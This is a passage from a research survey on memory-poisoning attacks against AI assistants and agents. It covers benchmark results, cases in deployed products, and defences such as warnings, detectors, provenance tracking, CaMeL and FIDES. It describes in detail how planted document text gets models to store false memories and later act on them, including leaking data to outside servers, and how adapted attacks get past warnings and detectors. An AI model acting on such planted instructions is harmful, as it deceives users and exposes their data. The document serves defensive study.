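Pulipaka and colleagues tested storage with 700 pairs, each a document and a false memory that an attacker wanted the assistant to keep. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, emails, code and company filings. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned behaviour, such as the user's supposed preference for a brand. In the other 200, it concerned an action, such as sending exported files to an outside address.

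The user asked an ordinary question about the document. An automated search had produced one reusable attack that could carry any of the false memories. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved something with the meaning the attacker intended, as judged by another language model.

They tested six models in two arrangements. In one, the model had a tool for saving memories. In the other, it had no such tool, and a separate language model, the memory manager, decided what to save after each reply.

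| Model | Behaviour, save tool | Behaviour, memory manager | Action, save tool | Action, memory manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

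Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, especially when the false memory concerned an action. It was also the most likely to tell the user about the attempt. In behaviour tests where a model had a save tool but stored nothing, Claude openly refused in 42 per cent of cases, while each of the other models did so in fewer than 5 per cent. The others mostly just answered the question, so a purchasing manager using one of them would usually not learn that the contract contained planted text, even when the attack failed.

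These rates depend heavily on the attack. An older, simpler attack made GPT-5.5 save the false behaviour memory in 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 99.8 per cent for the new one. A test with only the older attack would have made GPT-5.5 look safe. DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the memory in 79.0 per cent of cases even with the older attack.

How often a model stores planted memories also depends on the software around it. GPT-5.5 stored fewer when the researchers gave it documents and memories in a way that resembled Claude's or Gemini's software. They reconstructed the companies' setups partly from leaked prompts, so the real products may give different results.

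As a check, they repeated some successful attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The problem therefore exists in real products as well as in simulations, but these figures do not measure how often a typical attempt would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

### Storage without a save tool

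The tests with a memory manager show why removing the model's save tool may not keep planted instructions out of memory. The guarantee from tool removal still holds, but it doesn't cover the memory manager, which is not a tool in the granted set G and runs after every reply, whether or not the model has called a tool.

In these tests, the memory manager received only the user's question and the model's reply, not the document. An attack worked only if the document changed the reply and the memory manager then saved the planted claim from that reply. Content-only manipulation can therefore alter an assistant's memory even when the model calls no tools.

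All six models stored less in this arrangement, probably because an attack has to mislead two models in succession. The size of the reduction depends on the memory manager. For a sample of 70 documents, Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same replies to five different memory managers. Across replies from all six main models, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the planted memory in 24.3 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8 per cent. The more cautious memory managers often saved nothing when a case was doubtful.

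The main results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five models, so the range of 13.6 to 86.4 per cent for behaviour memories would probably be lower with most of the others. Even so, an operator who wants to prevent storage altogether has to turn off the program that saves memories as well as the function that the model can call.

### Recall and use

A stored memory does nothing until a later session recalls it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions that did not include the original document. They tested behaviour memories in conversations of three to six turns, and action memories in tasks in a simulated workplace using OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Half the new requests concerned the same subject as the planted memory.

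The researchers measured recall and use separately from storage so that they could fully test these later stages even in models that rarely saved planted memories. A separate model chose which memories to recall. The ranges below cover all six main models, and the last column counts only cases in which the planted memory was in the context window.

| Type of memory and later request | Recalled | Used |
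|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, related request | 90 to 95% | 42 to 85% |
| Behaviour, unrelated request | 3 to 8% | 0 to 6% |
| Action, related request | 94 to 98% | 60 to 89% |
| Action, unrelated request | 13 to 18% | 6 to 17% |

Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the high rates on related requests to "contextual assimilation", in which the model mistakes the planted memory for helpful background, such as a preference or a company rule. If someone asks for a shortlist, a note that the company has vetted a supplier looks like something an assistant should consider. The model can use the note and still appear to do what the user asked.

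A model that rarely saves planted memories may still act on them once they are in context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5 per cent of the planted action memories, but acted on 60 per cent of them when they were in context and relevant to the task. Memories meant to leak data were among the hardest to get into storage, but once they were in context, every model used them more often than any other type of action memory. An instruction to send files to a stranger probably looks suspicious in a document, but more like an ordinary office routine among the user's own preferences.

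The chance that an attack succeeds from beginning to end is the chance of storage, multiplied by the chance of recall after storage, multiplied by the chance of use after recall. For GPT-5.5 with a save tool, a behaviour memory and a related request, the separate results give

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50.

This is only an estimate, because the three rates come from different sets of tests. Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated coupled rates, which combine all the stages for the same 100 cases. GPT-5.5 stored all 100 planted memories, the recall model selected 95, and GPT-5.5 used 58, giving a coupled rate of 58.0 per cent. The rate was 54.0 per cent when the software put every stored memory into the context window, as the researchers say ChatGPT does. The rough estimate is consistent with both coupled rates, because the uncertainty in the use rate alone is about ten percentage points either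 way.

GPT-5.5's coupled rate for planted actions on related requests was 65.0 per cent with the recall model and 62.0 per cent with every memory in context. Claude's was 3.0 per cent in both arrangements, almost entirely because it stored so few planted actions.

### Requests on other subjects

On unrelated requests, GPT-5.5's coupled rate for behaviour memories was 0.0 per cent both with the recall model and with every memory in context. For action memories, the rates were 2.0 and 11.0 per cent respectively. The recall model left out most of the irrelevant memories, but GPT-5.5 acted on some of them when all were in context.

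Other assistants recall memories by searching for those closest in meaning to the request. This search always returns a fixed number of memories, even if none is relevant. With 40 to 60 memories in the store, a search that returned 15 included the planted behaviour memory for 34 to 44 per cent of unrelated requests. When it returned only five, the share fell to between 3 and 6 per cent.

The same change hardly helped with planted actions, which the search returned at least 98 per cent of the time in both cases. Pulipaka and colleagues say this is because the planted actions resemble the requests people make of agents. They estimate that Gemini, using such a search, would carry out the planted action in 27.5 per cent of unrelated tasks. This is probably too high, because it relies on a rate of use from just 12 cases that another recall method had selected. With every memory in context, Gemini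 carried out the planted action in 7.0 per cent of unrelated tasks.

Low rates on unrelated requests offer limited protection, because the attacker chooses the subject of the memory. The supplier only needs its note to return when the purchasing manager asks about suppliers, and the note can stay in memory until then.

### The same model in two agents

Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with another open-source agent, Hermes, on 3,240 test cases. In each case, the agent processed planted text during an ordinary task, such as reading a file or an email. The researchers then checked the agent's memory for the planted instruction and gave the agent a related request in a new session.

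OpenClaw stored the planted instruction in 34.25 per cent of cases on average, and 17.40 per cent of the stored instructions influenced the later session. The averages for Hermes were 66.67 and 64.70 per cent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives overall success rates of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes.

Storage rates varied by channel. Dash and colleagues tested two types of attack on explicit requests and two on standing policies, so each of those rows has two figures.

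| Channel | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | 18.25% and 67.89% | 42.67% and 76.00% |
| Standing policy | 8.33% and 31.67% | 64.50% and 73.33% |
| Automatic summarising | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| Turning experience into a procedure | Not available | 58.33% |

Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap must come mainly from their design. Hermes has a broader saving policy, and it summarises more easily because its threshold is low, at 2,200 characters. The difference in policy matters most for false statements presented as ordinary facts, which OpenClaw stored in 8.33 per cent of cases and Hermes in 64.50 per cent.

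The agents also recall memories differently. Hermes loads its saved memory at the start of every session, so a planted instruction is present whether or not the agent looks for it. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it, which keeps many stored instructions out of later sessions.

Pulipaka and colleagues also used OpenClaw but found that models acted on 60 to 89 per cent of relevant planted memories. Their figure covers only cases in which the memory had already reached the model, while the 17.40 per cent also covers cases in which OpenClaw never retrieved it. Pulipaka and colleagues also describe OpenClaw as loading all memories, which conflicts with the other paper's account. Versions or settings may differ, so the lower figure may not apply to all OpenClaw users.

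Dash and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to poison when they save and recall information more freely, although doing so helps them with long tasks. That seems plausible, but the study compared two agents that differ in several ways, so it cannot show which design choice matters most. It also used only one model, and another might store or follow more or fewer planted instructions. *MemPoison* (2026) suggests that the basic problem is more general, because its attacks worked across several memory systems and model families.

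The way the planted text reached the agent was also partly artificial. In the email, Slack and web tasks, the agent received it in a labelled block beside the user's request, with a warning that the block was untrusted. A real agent would fetch the text with a tool and might not get a warning.

### Cases in deployed products

Security researchers found this weakness in commercial assistants before these benchmarks existed. In 2024, Johann Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* that connected documents, uploaded images and web pages could all make ChatGPT save false memories. The planted text could also delete all of the user's saved memories. The web pages did not work at first, and Rehberger wondered whether the software blocked tools after reading untrusted content. Further tests ruled this out, since some web pages still triggered a save.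 OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

Rehberger's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red in February 2025, described a similar problem in Google's Gemini. Gemini generally avoided calling its memory tool while it processed an untrusted document. But the document still influenced the conversation afterward, and Gemini could save a false memory on a later turn. Google received the report in December 2024 and rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini showed a notice whenever it saved something, so an attentive user could have spotted the change.

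In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The paper demonstrated an attack on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. Text planted on a web page entered the assistant's memory through the automatic summary at the end of the session. The user saw nothing unusual in that session. In a later session, the assistant used its web tool to send the user's conversation history to an outside server.

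The demonstration used Amazon's default summarising prompt but left its optional protections, Bedrock Guardrails, turned off. Amazon said that turning on the protection against prompt attacks was an easy and effective remedy. Unit 42 agreed that the attack did not reveal a flaw specific to Bedrock. A single demonstration gives no success rate, but this one shows a complete attack through summarising, without the user explicitly asking to save anything.

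Microsoft's February 2026 report is the only one of these that covers real attempts by outsiders. Over 60 days of examining links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 different prompts written to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, much like the supplier in the earlier example.

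Microsoft counted attempts and did not establish how many assistants stored the recommendation. The prompts arrived through links that filled in the user's request, often behind a button offering a summary, so an assistant that distrusts documents might still accept the prompts as coming from the user. Microsoft said it had added protections to its Copilot assistant and could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in several cases.

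### Why a restriction ends with its session

A saved note can get around a limit that applies to one session, as it did with Meta's Rule of Two. If the assistant has the tools in G₁ when it reads the contract and those in G₂ in a later session, and x₁ and x₂ are the texts in the two context windows, the guarantees are

E(x₁) ⊆ G₁ and E(x₂) ⊆ G₂.

Neither guarantee applies the first session's limits to the second. If only G₂ contains an email tool, a memory in x₂ that came from the contract can cause an email that the contract could not have caused directly.

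In the tests of planted actions by Pulipaka and colleagues, the model only had to answer a question about a document in the first session. The harmful action came later, when an agent had tools for tasks such as handling files or managing servers. They explain that once a model accepts a planted memory as relevant, tools let it act on that memory directly. Rehberger's report on Gemini shows the same weakness within one conversation, where a restriction on one turn did not apply to the next.

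The software could give the agent fewer tools in the later session if it had a record that one of the recalled memories came from an untrusted file. But Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored memory came from. The note about the supplier may contain only the claim that the company has vetted the supplier, with no mention of the contract. The note may also have more authority than the contract had. In Amazon's service, for example, the saved summary becomes part of the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

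To keep the original restriction in force, an operator would have to withhold the email tool from every later session that recalls anything derived from the contract. If the purchasing manager's assistant summarises each session and loads those summaries into the next, one contract could affect nearly all later sessions, and the assistant might never be able to send email again.

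## Which defences protect memory itself?

In tests, the strongest defence is to record where each memory came from, so that ordinary software can block important actions based on untrusted memories. Warnings and detectors keep many planted instructions out of memory, but they fail on some models and often miss false statements that read like ordinary facts. None of these defences reliably stops a false memory from changing an answer, so the note saying the company has vetted the supplier could still influence the purchasing manager's shortlist.

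| Stage | Defence | What it can stop | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before storage | Switching memory off | Any new memory, and old ones if recall stops too | The assistant loses useful memories as well |
| Before storage | Warnings to the model, detectors | Mainly text that tells the model to save something | False statements that look ordinary |
| At storage | Narrow saving rules, user review | Memories that break the rules or that the user recognises as false | Lost facts and the user's time |
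| At recall | Ranking memories by source | False memories that compete with trusted ones | True facts from outside may disappear |
| Before an action | Checking the source behind each tool call | Actions based on untrusted memories | Extra confirmations, and no protection for answers |

### Switching memory off

Switching memory off works whatever the planted text says, provided the software stops both recall and all saving, including saving by any separate memory manager. If the software stops only saving, the assistant can still use a false note saved earlier.

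The assistant then forgets useful details too. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, simulated 60 sessions of office work in which 105 ordinary requests each needed a detail such as a supplier's bank account. Without memory, the user would have had to supply a detail every time. With memory and a strict defence, the user had to do so only about 15 times.

A less restrictive option is to turn off saving only in sessions that read outside files. The supplier's contract then couldn't reach a later session through memory, and the assistant would still remember what it learned in other sessions. The manager would lose only the useful information from that session, such as an agreed delivery date.

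### Warnings to the model

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four ways of telling a model not to save memories from documents:

- a plain warning in the developer's instructions
- an optimised warning, whose wording an automated search had refined against attacks
- marks around outside text, with a reminder not to save anything from it
- the marks and the plain warning together

They ran each defence against their standard attack and against a version adapted to that defence. The table gives the higher of the two rates at which models with a save tool stored false memories about behaviour. The "no defence" column covers only the standard attack.

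| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marks | Marks and plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 2.6% | 84.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 15.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 98.8% | 64.6% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 68.2% |

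Three of the four defences cut the attack success rate on Claude and Gemini to almost zero. On Kimi K2.6, the optimised warning let through 6.2 per cent of the standard attacks but 64.6 per cent of the adapted ones. Marks worked much better than the warning on Kimi but failed on DeepSeek and GPT-5.4. An operator therefore has to test a warning on the model it will protect, using attacks designed to defeat that warning, and repeat the test when the model changes.

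With either the plain or the optimised warning, models still saved what users directly asked them to save. But the warnings may make an assistant less useful in ordinary use, because an assistant that saves nothing from documents also misses correct facts, such as the supplier's delivery address.

A warning is much less useful once a false memory is already stored. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) studied Claude Code and OpenClaw, two agents in which software called a harness manages the model's tools and memory. Before and after each user request, they reminded the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and to ask before disclosing information because of a stored rule.

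The reminder cut storage of rules planted in PDF files from 83.3 to 6.7 per cent in Claude Code and from 53.3 per cent to zero in OpenClaw. It was less effective against rules planted in plain text, which can enter the agent's context directly. Storage of those rules fell from 96.7 to 84.4 per cent in Claude Code and from 100 to 66.7 per cent in OpenClaw.

When the rule was already in memory, an explicit reminder to ask first barely reduced data leaks in later sessions. Claude Code leaked data in 96.7 per cent of tests with or without the reminder, and OpenClaw's rate fell from 97.8 to 96.7 per cent with it. These tests covered only calendar tasks, where stored rules were especially effective, so a reminder might help more with other tasks.

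Running other tasks first does not reliably prevent leaks either. In separate tests without the reminder, Huang and colleagues gave the agents five harmless tasks before the one that could trigger the stored rule. OpenClaw's leak rate on email tasks fell from 36.7 to 10.0 per cent, but Claude Code's on calendar tasks fell only from 96.7 to 93.3 per cent.

### Detectors and false facts

A detector examines text before the assistant reads or saves it. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors that other researchers had built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as the judge, caught 67.67 per cent of memory attacks and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless texts. Even at that rate, if one document in 1,000 were poisoned, the operator would see about 15 false alarms for each attack caught.

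PromptArmor caught 84.44 per cent of attacks with explicit markers, such as a command to remember something. It caught only 42.50 per cent of those that resembled ordinary facts, records of past tasks or useful procedures.

Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the detectors using memory attacks. PromptArmor's detection rate fell slightly, to 61.60 per cent. PIGuard, a smaller detector, improved its detection rate from 38.33 to 47.67 per cent, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.33 to 5.33 per cent. PIGuard became better at finding ordinary-looking attacks and slightly worse at finding explicit ones. CommandSans improved most clearly, with its detection rate rising from 52.33 to 61 per cent and its false alarm rate falling from 45 to 8.67 per cent.

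Retraining a detector has limited value because the wording of a claim often doesn't show whether it is true. The contract's claim that the company has vetted the supplier reads the same whether it is true or false, so more examples cannot teach the detector to tell the difference. The detector would have to check the company's own records.

Pulipaka and colleagues report better results for detectors, but they tested attacks that explicitly try to make the model save something. Their best document scanner scored above 0.96 at locating the planted passage. They also trained classifiers on models' internal activity, which separated poisoned from clean documents with scores above 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using these classifiers requires access to the model's internals. Neither result shows that a detector could recognise a false fact with no instruction attached.

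*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company, against plain false statements. The test used 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, another model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer, such as the wrong number of music playlists. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2 per cent of the store.

Aegis screened all 360 memories before saving them and refused none. In a separate test, the same screening, with a language model as its last stage, caught 83.2 per cent of indirect injections. Aegis was therefore reasonably good at finding planted instructions but did not stop any false statements.

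### Saving rules and user review

An operator can reduce the problem by letting the assistant save less. Dash and colleagues recommend giving an agent precise rules about what it may store, rather than a general instruction to keep important information. For example, a rule could let the assistant save the manager's stated preferences but no claims about suppliers. They also recommend separating outside text from the user's own words when the agent decides what to save.

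Motwani's results show how much usefulness a model can lose by saving less. Without any defence, Claude Haiku 5.5 saved only 6 per cent of planted items, and 2 per cent later caused a wrong action. But it also saved only three of eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents. With no attacks, it completed 89 per cent of requests correctly without asking the user, while three less cautious models completed all of them.

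User review lets a person decide what the software remembers. The software can show each proposed memory and save it only after approval, or list saved memories for the user to delete. This works best for facts the user knows. The manager would probably notice a false preference for a brand, but might not remember whether a colleague had vetted the supplier. Showing the contract as the source would help, because the manager could see that the claim came from the party it benefits. Reviewing every memory also takes time, and approval can become routine, as with permission requests.

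### Ranking memories by source

If false memories get past these checks, the software can still prefer trusted ones at recall. Aegis gives each memory a score that combines its similarity to the question with the trust level of the channel it came through. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust.

The weights w_s and w_t set how much each part matters. Trust is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for ordinary internal ones. An untrusted memory therefore ranks above an internal one if its similarity is higher by more than

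0.7 × w_t / w_s.

At the product's default weights, 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, this margin is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the true evidence, so the default ranking made almost no difference. Changing the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust widened the margin to 0.544.

Karunanidhi measured how much useful memory survived by dividing the accuracy under attack by the accuracy on the clean store.

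| Store and ranking | Correct answers | Useful memory retained |
|---|---|---|
| No false memories | 85.0% | 100% |
| False memories, no ranking by source | 30.0% | 35% |
| False memories, default ranking | 31.7% | 37% |
| False memories, stronger ranking | 47.5% | 56% |

The stronger ranking appears partly successful because it excludes nearly everything from outside. Karunanidhi made another store with no false memories, in which the true answers had arrived through untrusted channels. The assistant answered 85.83 per cent of questions correctly without ranking by source, but only 4.17 per cent with the stronger ranking, because none of the memories containing the answers reached the model. It usually said it did not know, which is safer than a wrong answer but no more useful to someone who needs the supplier's current price.

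Karunanidhi argues that no choice of weights would solve this. The experiments measured only two settings, with one method of calculating similarity, but the arithmetic supports the argument. The margin has to exceed 0.32 to rank these false memories below trusted ones. A true outside fact would then also rank below every trusted memory within 0.32 of its similarity, and a store full of conversations on one subject contains many such memories. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of recalled text that can come from untrusted sources, which would leave some room for outside facts. Nobody has tested that design in Aegis yet.

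### Checking the source before an action

Software can enforce rules about a memory's source only if the record of that source survives. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how summarising removes this record. For example, an assistant might read a new bank account number in a supplier's contract and save it as "our payment account for this supplier", without recording that it came from the contract.

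Summaries can misrepresent the source of outside content even when an attack has little immediate effect. In one test with a small model, 8.3 per cent of attacks led to an unauthorised action, but 99.0 per cent of the summaries presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something similar.

Xu and colleagues propose a defence with three steps:

1. Write. The model writes the memory's content, while ordinary software records its source and level of trust from the channel through which the text arrived. The model cannot change this record. A claim drawn from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one.
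2. Bind. When the model proposes a tool call, the software finds the memories that supplied the important arguments, such as the account number. If several memories match, it uses the lowest trust level among them.
3. Gate. The software compares that level with the risk of the action. Outside information is enough for looking something up. Sending a message, making a purchase or changing a password requires a confirmation that the user gave through the interface for the same target.

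In the example, the manager later asks the assistant to pay an invoice. The software traces the account number to the contract and withholds the payment until the manager confirms the account. The assistant can still mention the number in a draft.

When the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, 93.3 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence. The three steps stopped every attack and allowed every confirmed legitimate action. This perfect separation partly reflects the design of the test, because the legitimate actions had recorded confirmations and the attacks did not.

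Other tests show that the steps depend on each other. When the source appeared only in the memory's text, with no check before the action, attacks still succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time with one small model and 100 per cent with another. When the check ran without reliable source records, it blocked every attack but also every confirmed action in those tests. The records also have to be correct, since forging 10 per cent of the confirmations let 8.8 per cent of attacks through.

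*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies two more ways to disguise a source. A trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, or several planted memories may seem to confirm each other. Louck's design gives a tool's output the trust level of the tool's least trusted input. An untrusted value can support an important action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. For the bank account, the sources could be the company's supplier register and the bank.

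Across eight models, disguised attacks succeeded 68 per cent of the time against a defence that judged the memory's content, and 47 per cent against one that traced how the memory was derived. None succeeded against Louck's design. But Louck also found that false memories still biased answers under every defence, including Louck's own, which blocks only consequential actions. For example, it would require confirmation for a payment to a new account but not for a shortlist that favours the supplier.

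### Labels, enforcement and the user's time

A simpler design would show the model each memory's source and leave the decision to it. Motwani compared this with software enforcement, using 150 planted items per model. The table gives the share of these items that later caused a wrong action. In the last column, a simulated user approved one in ten bad confirmation requests.

| Model | No defence | Source shown to the model | Source rules enforced by software |
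|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were enough to protect four of the six models in this test. Enforcement protected the other two as well, so changing models is less risky for an operator who relies on it. Llama's remaining failures all occurred when the simulated user approved a request it should have refused. When that user approved half of the bad requests, Llama's failure rate rose to 15.3 per cent.

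With no attacks, enforcement reduced the share of requests completed correctly without the user's help from between 89 and 100 per cent, depending on the model, to 86 per cent for every model. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the software treated it as the user's own statement. The user's extra work therefore grows with the number of new outside facts, not the number of requests.

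Showing labels without enforcing them reduced the performance of some careful models more. The two Claude models and Gemini completed only 70 to 75 per cent of requests without help. The software merged the user's answers with older untrusted entries, and the merged memories became untrusted, so the models asked the user the same questions again. Keeping trusted and untrusted memories separate prevented this.

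These attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defence. The simulated user also always knew the right answer when the model asked, whereas a real manager might check the account number against the same contract that supplied the false one. Confirmation is useful only if the person checks an independent source, such as the supplier register.

### Cleaning a poisoned store

Deleting the false note may leave other copies of it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, learned procedures and shared stores among the places where traces can remain.

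Deletion often works when the problem is a single memory. In *MemPoison*, deleting the planted memory and repeating the search restored more than 90 per cent of the affected answers. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a harder case, in which three memories held one wrong conclusion in different forms: raw evidence, an extracted observation and a short answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong answer. It recovered only when the software also reran the steps that the false memories had affected.

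Finding every copy of a planted item is much easier with a record of sources. At the end of Motwani's simulations, the software withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. None of the saved items remained when the system kept source records, but 67 to 93 per cent remained when it did not, depending on the model. *memorywire* (2026) scores seven ways of repairing a poisoned store on how well they remove false memories, keep good ones and prevent the false ones from returning. Deleting by untrusted source scored best, at 0.64, while detectors that examine content scored 0.036.

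Even the best of those scores is well below 1, partly because it is hard to remove a false memory without losing good ones. In *MemSecBench*, a benchmark of 310 cases, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair their own memories. The agents removed or corrected the false memory and kept all the required good ones in only 56.1 per cent of the successfully poisoned cases. In one example, the assistant saved a supplier's temporary payment instruction without its end date, and the repair has to remove that outdated instruction while keeping the supplier's valid preferences.

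*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating suspect memories and recording what came from them before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to trace the rest. Taken together, these findings suggest the following order for the manager's company:

1. Stop the assistant from recalling the suspect note, and pause new saves.
2. Trace the note to the contract, and find every summary, ranking and procedure that drew on either.
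3. Delete or correct the affected memories, and restore good ones from a clean copy if necessary.
4. Rerun work that used the false information, such as the supplier shortlist.
5. Ask related questions in a new session to check that the false claim no longer affects the answers.

Someone also has to review decisions made while the note was in use, because cleaning the memory will not cancel a contract that the manager has already signed.

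## Can layered defences make up for what restriction misses?

Layered defences can stop most of the harmful tool actions that restriction still allows, but they protect answers much less well. The most reliable layers are fixed rules about where data came from and where it may go. These rules can prevent a hidden instruction in the supplier's contract from determining who receives an email or a payment, but they can't verify that the summary states the right price. For that, the purchasing manager has to rely on the model's resistance to injection, on detectors and on checking the contract.

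### The arithmetic of layers

The argument for layers is that an attack has to get past every one of them. If a detector misses 10 per cent of attacks and another safeguard misses 20 per cent, the share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(other safeguard misses, given that the detector missed).

If the detector and the other safeguard fail independently, the share of attacks that get past both is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent. But if every attack that gets past the detector also gets past the other safeguard, the share is 0.10 × 1, or 10 per cent, and the other safeguard adds no protection.

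Safeguards of the same kind often fail together. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, on 8,400 emails, some claiming authority for a request and the others neutral. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The emails contained none of the stock phrases that such detectors are trained to recognise, so an operator would gain little from running both.

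A safeguard that does not act on a particular harm misses all of it, so it multiplies the risk by 1. Removing the email tool may keep the rival quotations safe, but it does not change the chance of a false price in the summary. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and argues more generally that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Such a control can still stop the attack's consequences. A check on payments won't find a false account number in memory, but it can block a payment to that account.

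Repeated attempts weaken every probabilistic layer, as in the earlier example of a planted page that a model reads 50 times. But real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, the 4.7 per cent success rate of a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 would have grown to about 99 per cent after a hundred attempts, instead of the 63 per cent that Narisetty and colleagues cite. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some test situations and succeeded quickly in others, which is better for the defender but still far from safe.

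Adding layers can also block more legitimate tasks. If two safeguards each wrongly block 5 per cent of them, together they block between 5 and 10 per cent.

### CaMeL: a plan that the document cannot change

The case for layering is therefore strongest when the safeguards work in different ways. Information-flow control is one candidate to add to tool restriction. It labels data by source and enforces rules on what each source may influence or reach. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does this with two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out a plan step by step.

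Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the supplier's contract and wants it emailed to the finance director. Following the description in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A privileged model reads only the manager's request and writes a plan: open the contract, summarise it, and send the summary to the director.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the contract and writes the summary.
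3. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those records with a security policy and refuses any call that breaks it.

A hidden instruction in the contract reaches only the quarantined model. The instruction cannot add a step to the plan or replace the director's address, because the plan and the address both came from the manager's request. A tool filter would have allowed the email tool for this task, and the same model would then have read the contract and chosen the recipient.

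Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering or two methods that rearrange or mark the prompt, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

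CaMeL depends on several assumptions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that it trusts the user's prompt, which may contain text pasted from elsewhere, and that it does not address side channels, such as information leaking through timing. They propose screening the prompt and checking the output for leaked instructions. These additions could help, but if they rely on recognising attacks, they will have the same weaknesses as other detectors. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that this family of designs assumes the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy.

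The manager's summary is also still vulnerable. The quarantined model reads the hidden instruction before writing the summary, so the manager may receive the wrong price even though neither the plan nor the recipient would look unusual.

### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives every piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Anything derived from two sources is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read the result:

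readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose the manager and the finance director may read a rival's quotation, and the manager and the supplier may read the contract. Only the manager may then read a comparison that draws on both. Software checks the data's labels before each tool call. Under the strictest version of the rules, a consequential action must depend only on trusted data, and a message may go only to people allowed to read everything in it.

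Once an ordinary agent with these rules reads one untrusted document, its whole context counts as untrusted, and the software blocks most of what it tries next. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. If the task requires a summary, a quarantined model reads the text and stores the summary in another variable.

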